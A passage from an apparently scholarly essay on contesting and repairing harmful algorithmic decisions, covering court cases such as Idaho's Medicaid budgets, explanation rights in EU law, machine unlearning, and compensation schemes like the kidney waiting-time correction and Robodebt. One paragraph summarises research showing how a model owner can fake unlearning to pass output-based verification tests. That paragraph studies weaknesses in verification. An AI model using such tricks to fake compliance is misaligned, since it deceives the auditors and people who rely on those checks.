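Strong cases may be more likely both to get access to evidence and to win, so Stewart does not conclude that access causes success. Suppose 95% of strong cases and 5% of weak ones succeed, with or without access. If 90 of 100 strong cases and 10 of 100 weak ones get access, the success rate is 86% with access and 14% without. Lawyers also turn down cases they cannot prove, and plaintiffs may drop a case when the evidence shows that nothing was wrong.

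Part of the link comes from how Stewart defined access. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, but people who can do that already have a better case. Challengers whose claims remained general counted as having no access.

Stewart also coded all the cases alone. When Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later, 47 got the same answer on access, which shows that the coding was consistent but not that another person would agree with it. The paper also gives different counts of resolved cases without access. One table has 13 instead of 11, and the full list appears to have 14. The difference between 11 and 14 comes from three cases that the discussion describes as having had access but the list records as having had none. Even if 14 is correct, only one of those cases succeeded.

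Some of the 13 failures on the list seem to have had other causes. Three were challenges by Uber or Lyft drivers that ended because of arbitration clauses, and two were complaints that the US Federal Trade Commission did not act on. Better evidence might not have helped these people, since they had no forum for their claims.

The successes are also mixed, and include a research study, the audit of the US health model that predicted costs. Stewart also records full access in a case about SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined databases to look for welfare fraud, but the state never disclosed SyRI's risk model, so outsiders could not tell whether it learned from its results. The District Court of The Hague ruled against the state in 2020, partly because nobody could check how the system worked. People can therefore sometimes win by persuading a court that they were entitled to evidence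 they did not get.

### Care budgets in Idaho

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Each has a yearly budget. In 2011 the state's health department told some of them that their budgets would fall, and they sued.

The department calculated the budgets with a system trained once, on records from 2009 and 2010. The system was easy to read. One plaintiff's budget for 2011 to 2012 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and made similar adjustments for the other items on a form. The system was roughly the kind of model Rudin recommends, but it was not a good one.

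In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, Judge B. Lynn Winmill described in 2016 how the department had built its budget tool. The department started with 3,512 records but could use only 733, about a fifth, because the others were wrong, incomplete or impossible to match to a person. One record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of participants. They knew they should recalculate it every year but never did, and they never checked how many people were getting too little. Staff had once reviewed individual budgets by hand and raised 62% of those they reviewed, but the department then abolished this process.

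Most of Stewart's five failures occurred in this one programme. The letters about the cuts said only that several factors might have affected the budget, not which ones had affected a particular person, according to an earlier ruling quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014). Some inputs came from a test booklet of about 20 pages that an assessor scored by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing, because its publisher wanted to protect its sales and keep the questions confidential.

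To get a higher budget on appeal, participants had to show that they needed it for their "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. The hearing officer could send a case back but could not change the budget. Many participants could not have appealed without help. In 2015, 859 of them had no guardian and did not live with a close relative, and the department paid nobody for preparing an appeal.

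Winmill ruled that the unreliable tool and the appeal process violated the participants' constitutional right to due process. The department had to give reasons, write down its standards, let people use the booklet at hearings and make sure each person had someone competent to help. Three months later, in *Partial Declaratory Judgment*, Winmill (2016) added that the department had to open its budget information to inspection, with redactions only to protect privacy or legal privilege.

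The ruling did not determine anyone's correct budget, but the case has protected participants' budgets, including those of people who never complained. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, budgets will stay at the highest level each participant has had since July 2011 until a new model is ready.

The department agreed to replace the tool in a settlement that the court approved in 2017, but it missed the court's June 2022 deadline. In March 2025 it was in contempt of court and still had no new tool, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025). Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) report in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* that the work remained unfinished in 2026.

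One reason was another secret document, the user's manual for the new assessment the department had chosen. The publisher refused to show it to participants. After the court ruled that participants were entitled to it, the publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start looking for a tool again. The ruling protected people's ability to challenge future budgets, but it also prolonged the use of the old tool, which the court had found unconstitutional.

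Few people could have brought such a case over a single wrong budget. Winmill awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers about $400,000 for four years of work, before the settlement and the disputes that followed it.

### Winning over procedure

Arkansas used a fixed-rule system for a similar purpose. Nurses used to ask disabled people more than 280 questions and then decide how many hours of home care each person needed. From 2016 a set of rules instead sorted people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours, as described in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*. Legal Aid, which represented the people who sued, adds that the state admitted losing the data behind those numbers. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the plaintiffs alleged that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their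 favour.

In May 2018 a judge barred the department from using the algorithm because it had not given the public proper notice, Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The department passed an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm. The judge held it in contempt, but the state Supreme Court overturned that finding in 2019 by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. If a court objects only to the lack of notice, an agency can publish the same formula and use it again.

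The state could not go back to letting nurses decide either, because a federal official told it that the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Pi and colleagues report that Arkansas eventually abandoned the system after lawsuits and public protest.

The main issue in *Houston Federation of Teachers* was secrecy. Houston's school district judged teachers partly by a score from EVAAS, a statistical model that estimates how much each teacher has improved pupils' test results. SAS, a private company, recalculated the scores each year from new test results, so the model did not learn from the district's dismissals. SAS kept its method secret. In 2017, a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check a score that could lead to their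 dismissal.

The judge was also troubled by how the scores depended on one another. The district had told teachers that it could not recalculate a single score, because that would mean repeating the whole analysis and might change everyone else's result. The benefits agency's monthly ranking has a similar problem. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores if the teachers could not verify them. Stewart's list does not include this case, which might have counted as a second success without access.

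Secrecy did not help Eric Loomis in this way when he challenged the use of his COMPAS score. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld his sentence in 2016, reasoning that he could at least check his questionnaire answers and the public records behind the score. It also required future scores to come with a written warning about the program's limits. Strandburg observes in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that courts seem to treat such scores as a kind of factual evidence. A judge can give evidence more or less weight, whereas the Idaho formula set the budget by itself. This may help explain why the courts in Idaho and Houston were more demanding, although the courts and circumstances also differed.

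Courts outside the United States have also dealt with fixed-rule systems. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is a small monthly payment for adults with almost no income. Software compares applications with government databases and bank records, so a gift or loan from a relative can look like income. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the grant's rules unconstitutional. These included the requirement to apply online and a ban on new evidence in appeals, which prevented applicants from correcting a misleading bank record. The government sought leave to appeal, which under South African law normally suspends a court's order.

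In Spain, the transparency group Civio spent years asking for the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had found that the program rejected people who were entitled to the discount. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access to the code. For a fixed-rule program like BOSCO, the source code contains the rules that decide a case. With a self-learning system, a group like Civio would also need the fitted weights and, to find out where they came from, the training data.

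### Rights to an explanation in Europe, Britain and the United States

Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, matter most here. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that the law authorises. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let people ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to see the data an organisation holds about them and, if an automated decision falls under Article 22, to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

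Since a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, adding a person at the end of the process is less likely to exempt a decision from Article 22. SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The ruling makes the company that has the model answerable for it, although how strongly a bank must rely on the score remains open to argument. Stewart objects that the court did not consider whether people can test the system.

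In 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

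The court thus accepted something close to a counterfactual explanation. The right to see the data is probably more useful than such an explanation to an applicant whose file lists the employer of someone with the same name. The reference to principles "actually" applied could also be important for self-learning systems, because an organisation would seem to need an archive of old versions of its system to comply.

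Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including many in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a human makes the final decision based on the system's output. It does not apply where other EU law already gives the same right.

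This right, set out in Article 86, was due to apply from August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed the duties for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right is not one of those duties, but it depends on a system being legally classed as high-risk, so people may find it hard to use before then.

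The European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. One would make it easier to use automated decisions for contracts, even if a person could have made the same decision. Another would let organisations refuse data requests that they consider an abuse of the right of access. The second change could do more damage to people who want to contest a decision, because they often need their file to find out whether they have a case.

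The UK has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can automate most significant decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about each decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention.

The United States has no general right to an explanation. Lenders must tell people the main reasons for refusing them credit, but Stewart points out that an applicant told that their debts are too high for their income cannot check the lender's calculation or find out whether correcting a disputed debt would have changed the outcome. People who receive public benefits can rely on the constitutional right to due process, as they did in Idaho, but that right generally does not bind private lenders or employers.

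### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes that anyone who receives an unfavourable decision should have 30 days to ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of their data and see how the result changes. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in the person's favour. This would give organisations a reason, which the Dutch tax authority lacked, to archive their models.

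In Stewart's invented example, an employer's software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference but would not have to hire her, because Stewart treats such a result as grounds for an appeal, not as proof that the decision was wrong.

The proposal is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want, but Stewart adds enforcement and a rule about lost versions. One weakness is that people have to guess which facts to change, and many would need professional help. For fraud detection, Stewart would allow access only through licensed representatives, because unrestricted testing could teach people how to avoid a check. The benefits agency's applicants would therefore depend on an intermediary. An organisation could also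 treat test queries differently from real ones, so regulators would have to run unannounced tests.

### How organisations resist

Rights protect people less if organisations can delay or evade them. Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI systems, using news reports, official statements and legal documents, and grouped the organisations' responses into six kinds. Organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted how people could complain, defended the system as the best choice, kept information secret, or made small concessions and delayed larger ones.

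Arkansas did nearly all of these things. Its officials pointed to people whose care hours had risen, although almost half of the recipients had suffered large cuts. They called the algorithm "much more objective" than human assessment. They argued that people had to go through the department's own appeals before they could sue, but the state's Supreme Court rejected this argument. They also made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit of the whole system. In another case, the software company Workday argued that it was not responsible for alleged hiring discrimination because employers made the decisions, but the court did not accept this.

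Some organisations quickly dropped algorithms that people had objected to. In 2020 the British government withdrew an algorithm for school exam grades, and Stanford University dropped one that had placed very few of its junior doctors among the first to receive Covid vaccines. Neither algorithm was self-learning. Pi and colleagues note that in both cases the harm was immediate, everyone knew who was responsible, and a cheap alternative was available. Britain could use teachers' grades, while the Idaho department had no replacement ready.

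Pi and colleagues chose well-documented disputes and stopped when further cases added nothing new, so their study cannot show how common each response is. It also leaves out organisations that quietly corrected a mistake after receiving a letter.

Some delays have causes other than bad faith. Pi and colleagues treat Idaho's slow progress as strategic delay, but the US District Court for the District of Idaho, which had more detailed evidence, found that the department had made "serious and significant efforts". The department had been willing to share the manual that the publisher withheld, and a condition on federal funding would have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side. The court called the matter close, but found the department in contempt because it had decided by itself to postpone the new tool, without seeking extra money or a later deadline.

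### Individual rights and public scrutiny

Even if organisations met every request promptly, individual explanations might not give people much control. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that counterfactual explanations help people get what they want but also give the state more power over their lives. If a child protection agency used them to tell parents how to keep their child, its algorithm might recommend moving house or getting mental health treatment. The parents would hardly dare to refuse, and they could not judge whether the advice made sense. Human officials make such demands too, but parents can argue with them. Pamuk adds that people who follow the advice confirm the patterns in the model, which makes it look more accurate and makes it harder to reform.

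Most citizens and officials need an expert to interpret full technical disclosure. These experts often work for the companies that build the systems. They choose what to emphasise and leave out, and the public cannot tell whether they have chosen fairly.

Pamuk would rather have governments justify the system as a whole. They would have to defend what it predicts, the limits they put on it, and its effects on different groups, by standards that citizens can debate politically. This approach suits the dispute over the aims of the UK's liver score, because explaining one patient's score cannot settle that dispute.

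Public scrutiny suits other problems less well. A public debate about the aims of fraud detection would not correct an applicant's file that wrongly lists a stranger's job. Small groups may also do badly in politics. Idaho's vague "health and safety" test came from the elected legislature, and 3,600 disabled adults are not many voters. They got further in court, where each had a right to due process and could use it in a joint lawsuit. Public scrutiny may therefore depend on individual rights more than the contrast between the two suggests.

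Strandburg is concerned with an earlier stage, when an agency decides its rules. Legislators, judges and the public can read an ordinary rule and think of unusual cases in which it would go wrong, but they cannot do this with an opaque model. Strandburg gives the example of models that predict which pneumonia patients are in danger. A readable model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had routinely sent them to intensive care, where they did well. The researchers noticed the mistake and realised that a more accurate but opaque model had presumably learned it too. Without the readable model, they would probably have missed it.

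Even when a model is opaque, an agency can tell the public what it predicts, which facts it uses, which parts of the decision it leaves to people and how staff should combine the score with other information. The agency can also describe the training data and publish test results. Strandburg wants US agencies to disclose all this when they propose a rule that relies on such a model, and would not accept trade secrecy as an excuse for withholding the main design choices. But a law that demanded a full account of every calculation might backfire, because agencies and courts could respond by denying that a model is a rule at all.

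Public comment would work best for systems that stay the same. Arkansas could publish its 23 groups once and invite comments. An agency that refits its model every month would have a new one before the public finished commenting on the last. It could instead publish the target, features and refitting method, report test results for each version, and ask for comments again when it changed the target or features. People could then object to how the agency produces its rules, but they still could not read the rule that applied to them in a given month.

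## Repairing the model and making good past decisions

A court ruling or a damning audit does not repair anything by itself. If someone proves that double-counted salaries delayed 30 of the benefits agency's applicants, the agency still has to repair the model and make up for the delays to those 30 people. Most of the technical research is about changing models, which is usually the easier job.

### Changing the target, the features or the data

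A model that predicts the wrong thing needs a new target. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, replaced cost with illness as the target in the US health model. This works only if the organisation has recorded a measure closer to the outcome it cares about.

Removing a feature is simpler to order and to announce, but often does less than people expect. Say the agency's inspectors have been stricter with foreign nationals, so that a foreign applicant is 10 percentage points more likely to have a recorded error than a citizen who is otherwise similar. The agency uses a linear model with two features. One is nationality, with a weight of $\beta = 0.10$, and the other is whether the person registered in the country within the past two years, with a weight of $\gamma$. If the agency drops nationality and refits the model, the weight of recent registration becomes

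$$\gamma' = \gamma + \beta\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the share of foreign nationals among recent arrivals minus their share among everyone else. With shares of 60% and 10%, $\delta$ is 0.5, and being a recent arrival now adds five more points to the score than before. Foreign nationals still score higher on average because of the inspectors' strictness, though by less than before. Citizens who have just moved back from abroad now score higher too.

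The agency could also remove recent registration, but a third feature, such as having no previous landlord, might partly replace it. The agency could address the cause by correcting the verdicts, for example by having inspectors who cannot see an applicant's nationality recheck a random sample. It would then retrain the model from scratch, which takes minutes on an ordinary computer when the data is a few thousand rows of recorded facts.

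None of these changes affects a past decision, so the agency still owes the 30 people from March something for the wait.

### Removing the influence of bad records

Retraining from scratch is much more expensive for a large neural network. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training records without paying that price. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the records to forget, $A$ the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

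$$U(A(D), D, F) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus F),$$

which means that the result has the same probability distribution as a model trained without $F$. (The definition compares distributions because training involves random choices.) Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. In one common version, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$P\bigl(U(A(D),D,F) \in S\bigr) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,P\bigl(A(D \setminus F) \in S\bigr) + \delta,$$

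and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. Here $\delta$ is a small allowance and has nothing to do with nationality. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", insists on this comparison with a retrained model. Teaching a model to stop giving a certain answer may be useful, but it is something else.

*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a way to do exact unlearning with less computation. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains one component on each and combines their outputs. To forget a record, the developer retrains only the component that used it. The amount of retraining depends on how many components used faulty records. If the agency has 20 components and the 30 faulty records are scattered among them at random, it will have to retrain about 16 components on average. If it has one component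 for each month and all the faulty records come from March, it will have to retrain only the March component.

Even this takes too much computation for large language models, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey that also names verification as a key challenge. Approximate methods are faster, but *SMS* (2025) notes that they lose some effectiveness and can make the model less useful. Many also lack a proven bound like the one above. For instance, *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) compares the methods it tests with full retraining but does not guarantee that they match it.

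An outsider may also be unable to tell whether unlearning has happened. Most tests check a model's answers for signs that it was trained on the deleted records. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, devised two ways to fake unlearning. To fake forgetting a whole category, they adjusted only the model's last layer. To fake forgetting single records, they left the model unchanged and intercepted queries about those records, returning answers typical of records outside its training data. In their experiments on image classifiers, both methods nearly always passed tests based on outputs. Comparing the model's internal representations before and after the claimed unlearning exposed nearly all the fakes, but this requires access to both versions.

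These difficulties hardly matter for the agency's small model, since the agency can retrain it. But exact unlearning doesn't remove the faulty March verdicts' influence on which data the agency collected later. If the agency removes those verdicts and retrains on the remaining data, that data still includes the results of the 200 checks in April, and a model that had learned from the faulty verdicts chose those 200 applications. Without the faulty verdicts, the agency would have checked somewhat different people and would now have different data. The definition of exact unlearning takes $D \setminus F$ as given, so it ignores this indirect influence. Removing it would require new checks, preferably random ones.

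### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The company had to delete photos from closed accounts and the algorithms it had built with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to pay a $1.5 million penalty and destroy any algorithms derived from data its app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

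The order closest to allocation came in December 2023. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to alert staff to suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, false matches led staff to follow, search or publicly accuse innocent customers, and were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The case did not depend on whether the software learned from its own matches. The order required Rite Aid to delete the images and the models derived from them, and banned it from using such technology for surveillance for five years, but included no payments to the customers.

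Deleting a model takes away what a company gained from data it should not have used, and probably deters others, but it does not make up for the harm the model has already done to people. It can even make their position worse, because if Rite Aid or the benefits agency destroys its model, nobody can rerun past cases to find out who else it wrongly selected. A court could avoid this by having an independent party keep a sealed copy of the model until all claims are settled.

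### Giving back time on the kidney waiting list

The best example of a large retroactive repair involves a fixed formula. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. This estimate, called eGFR, is above 90 in most healthy younger adults. In the United States, adults on the kidney transplant list can start to collect waiting time once their eGFR falls to 20 or below, or when they begin dialysis. From 1999 the standard formulas also raised the result for Black patients, by 21% in the original formula and 16% in a later one (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*). Black patients therefore had to be sicker than others before their waiting time began.

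The organisation that runs the US transplant system, the OPTN, banned formulas with race in July 2022. This helped future patients but did not restore the time that people already on the list had lost. A second rule, which took effect in January 2023, dealt with them. Poff (2022), in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate*, explains who qualified. A Black candidate needed an old test result that was above 20 with the race adjustment and at or below 20 without it. If $x$ is the result without the adjustment and $k$ is the multiplier, the condition is

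$$x \leq 20 < kx.$$

With the original multiplier of 1.21, the unadjusted result $x$ has to lie between about 16.5 and 20. For example, a result of 22 with the adjustment and 19 without it qualified, but 14 with it and 11 without it did not, because the patient was below the threshold either way. The candidate's waiting time then started on the date of the qualifying test, even if the hospital did not put them on the list until years later.

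The OPTN decided against giving everyone the same amount of extra time because the formula had delayed some people far longer than others. Recalculating each case was feasible because many laboratories had printed both results, one for Black patients and one for everybody else, on the same report. If a report showed only one result, the hospital could put the old measurements into a formula that did not use race. Hospitals had a year to search their waiting lists. The first draft made this voluntary, but public commenters strongly favoured making it mandatory.

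*1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) found that hospitals had corrected the waiting times of 13,528 patients by early January 2024. The median gain was 1.7 years and the largest was 21. Of these patients, 2,709 had received a kidney from a deceased donor and 158 from a living one. A later study, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), counted more than 21,000 candidates with corrected waiting times and 7,484 transplants among them by June 2025. Many of these recipients would eventually have received a kidney without the correction, so the number of transplants does not measure its effect.

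Comparisons over time give a better idea of the rule's effect. The later study, which covered 181,314 candidates according to HealthDay (2026), found that the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the rule took effect and then levelled off. One would expect this levelling off from a one-time credit. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, had also found a rise for Black candidates and none for similar candidates of other races. They saw no such difference in waiting-list deaths, which were falling for both groups. A kidney specialist quoted in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* describes the credit as the repayment of a debt and points out that getting onto the list is still hard.

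### Who could not get their time back

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received a correction. Some of the rest did not qualify, for example because nobody had tested their kidneys until they failed. Others may have qualified but been unable to prove it.

Obayemi and colleagues studied what happened to 274 Black patients at a large Chicago hospital whom the transplant system had identified for review.

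| Result of the review | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| No suitable laboratory record found | 104 |
| Already off the list | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Almost as many people lacked a record as received a correction. Nobody knows how many of the 104 would have qualified, because only the missing test could show that. The hospital searched its own electronic records, but an old result might have been at an emergency department, a family doctor's practice or a commercial laboratory. Obayemi and colleagues suggest paying staff to help patients find these results.

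The correction came too late to help the 26 patients who already had a new kidney. Some of them may have spent extra years on dialysis, and a better place on a list they had left could not make up for that. The correction also came too late for those who had died. The rule did nothing for people whose adjusted results had looked too healthy for their doctors to refer them for a transplant.

The effort also varied between hospitals. All 230 active kidney programmes certified that they had searched their lists and told their patients, but the OPTN had not asked for the names of patients they had judged ineligible. Collecting those names would have required another round of public comment and delayed the start. The OPTN was probably right to put speed first when patients were dying on the list, but it then had little way to check the certifications. In *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy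 Requirements* (Poff, 2025), a committee proposed that hospitals record where they search for old results and tell every candidate what they found. It noted that some programmes might not be telling patients about their eligibility or the outcome. Several professional committees objected to notifying past candidates because of the work involved.

### Moving one person up a list

Giving a patient time back on a waiting list delays the patients they overtake. Suppose four patients could use the same kidneys, one kidney arrives each month, and the patient who has waited longest gets it. They have waited 60, 54, 48 and 42 months. The hospital then credits the last patient with 20 months, for a total of 62. This patient now gets the next kidney, three months sooner than before, and the other three each wait one month longer, so the four patients' combined wait stays the same.

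The other three did nothing wrong, and one of them might die in the extra month. But part of their lead over the fourth patient existed only because the formula had started counting that patient's waiting time late. Leaving the order alone would have made the fourth patient, whom the formula had already disadvantaged, wait months longer. This seems a good enough reason to make the correction, even though it may harm the other three.

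The official figures give some reason to doubt the conclusion of some commentators that the kidney correction harmed nobody. They based that conclusion on the lack of a significant change in the transplant rate for other patients. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after it, which include the first year and a half of corrections. Kidney transplants rose from 49,296 to 54,621. Transplants to Black patients rose from 13,993 to 16,488, and every other recorded group also received more.

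If Black patients had kept their earlier share of 28.4%, they would have received about 15,500 of the later transplants, about 980 fewer than they did. The correction is unlikely to explain all 980, because other things changed too and the totals include kidneys that living donors gave to a particular person. But a kidney that goes to one patient cannot go to another. Because the supply was growing, other patients' transplants still increased, but by less than they would have without the correction. That difference was spread over so many people that a study could easily miss it. If the supply had been constant, some groups would have received fewer kidneys than before.

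Scarcity matters less when the system distributes a burden. The agency checked 200 applications in March. If its import program had worked, it would have checked 30 other applications instead of the 30 it wrongly delayed. It can compensate the people it delayed without now checking those it overlooked.

### Paying money instead

Governments can compensate people for several years of wrong decisions without taking a place from anyone else. Three large schemes show how long compensation can take. The Dutch scheme compensates parents for the childcare benefit scandal as a whole, in which the self-learning risk model was only one factor. The other two schemes followed wrong decisions by fixed-rule systems.

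| Scheme | From first harm to payment | People | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch recovery operation | For a benefit stopped in 2014, about 7 years to the basic payment and up to 11 to the full assessment | About 42,000 parents | More than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 |
| Robodebt, Australia (fixed rules) | 2015 to 2020 for refunds; a further settlement in 2025 | About 381,000 people with money to get back | About A$751 million in refunds, plus settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million |
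| MiDAS, Michigan (fixed rules) | 2013 to about 2017 for refunds; 2024 for the settlement | About 40,000 wrongly accused; roughly 3,000 shared the settlement | About $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement |

The Dutch government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, then assessed each case to see whether the parent should get more. By the end of 2025 it had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, though answers published by the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026), mention some parents as exceptions. Recognised victims received about €40,400 on average, according to the same answers. Dividing the total by this average gives the 42,000 parents in the table. The total excludes other help, such as paying off debts and payments to the children.

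About 60% of the recognised parents received exactly €30,000, the minimum, even after years of individual assessment. The government can pay a flat sum without reconstructing every old decision, but it will be too much for some people and too little for others. Some parents are still waiting for compensation for additional losses, while Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledges questions in parliament after press reports of possible overcompensation. Given the state of the records, overpaying some people seems better than underpaying others.

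Robodebt compared people's benefit payments with their yearly income from tax records, which the software divided evenly across 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job, the software could calculate an income of A$500 for every fortnight, including those when they had no income and correctly received benefits. The scheme then treated them as owing money unless they could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

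The government conceded in a court case in November 2019 that it could not lawfully base a debt on this averaging alone, and started refunds in July 2020. Once it had decided to pay, repayment went much faster than in the Netherlands. The same unlawful step had produced all the debts, so officials could find them in the records and return what people had paid without judging each case. The A$112 million settlement in 2021 averaged less than A$300 per person and did not cover distress. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and found evidence of how officials had kept the scheme going. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

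From October 2013, Michigan used software called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud. When its records did not match, MiDAS sent the person questions, often through an online account they no longer used. If they did not answer in time, it could rule that they had committed fraud without human involvement. Michigan then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 of these fully automated decisions and reversed 93%. Returning the money did not undo the bankruptcies of people who could not pay in the meantime. The claim for damages was not settled until 2022, because the state argued all the way to its Supreme Court that people could not sue it for such violations of their rights.

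In all three countries, the authorities could return money with some effort, but not homes, careers or health. In the Netherlands, some of the affected parents also had their children taken into care, though it is disputed how often the debts were the cause. Much of the damage happened while people were waiting, so a faster process would have prevented some of it.

### What an organisation has to keep

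To find everyone the payroll error affected, the agency would correct the salaries in the March data, rerun the March model on all 10,000 applications and compare the new top 200 with the old one. This requires the exact model from March, the data as they stood on the day, the resulting scores and the number of checks.

The March data would be easy to store. With 300 features per person and eight bytes for each, they take up about 24 megabytes. Privacy is a more serious concern than storage, since the agency would be keeping years of income and address records, including those of people it never checked. It could encrypt the archive and open it only for appeals and audits, but it would still have to decide when to delete it. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. That looks far too short, because the kidney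 correction relied on test results that were up to 21 years old, and the Dutch, Australian and American payments came years after the harm.

The organisation should also archive its rules and instructions. The Dutch study *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* does not judge old decisions, partly because the law and the available information might have changed since.

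The kidney correction, the most realistic test of stored inputs, worked where hospitals could find the old results and failed elsewhere. Archiving every version of a self-learning model is still mostly a proposal as a means of redress. It is technically routine, and the legal presumption Stewart proposes for missing versions would encourage it. But there seems to be no documented case of a public body using such an archive to find and compensate everyone an old version had wronged. The Dutch attempt to reconstruct past selections failed because no such archive existed.

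An organisation also needs a list of everyone who received a score, so that it can send them the correction. Some laws already require this kind of notice. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation that corrects someone's data must tell the recipients unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In the United States, people who get an error removed from their credit report can have the credit bureau notify those who recently received the report. It is less clear whether these laws require recipients to reopen decisions based on the incorrect data. Stewart gives the example of a credit bureau that admits an error but does not even update its own record.

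Finally, the organisation can suspend the effects of a decision while someone reviews it. In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state generally may not stop a person's welfare payments before giving them a hearing. The freeze on care budgets in Idaho has a similar effect. Suspension helps even when the records are poor, because there is less to undo later. But it cannot help when a scarce resource must be allocated immediately, such as when a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it today.
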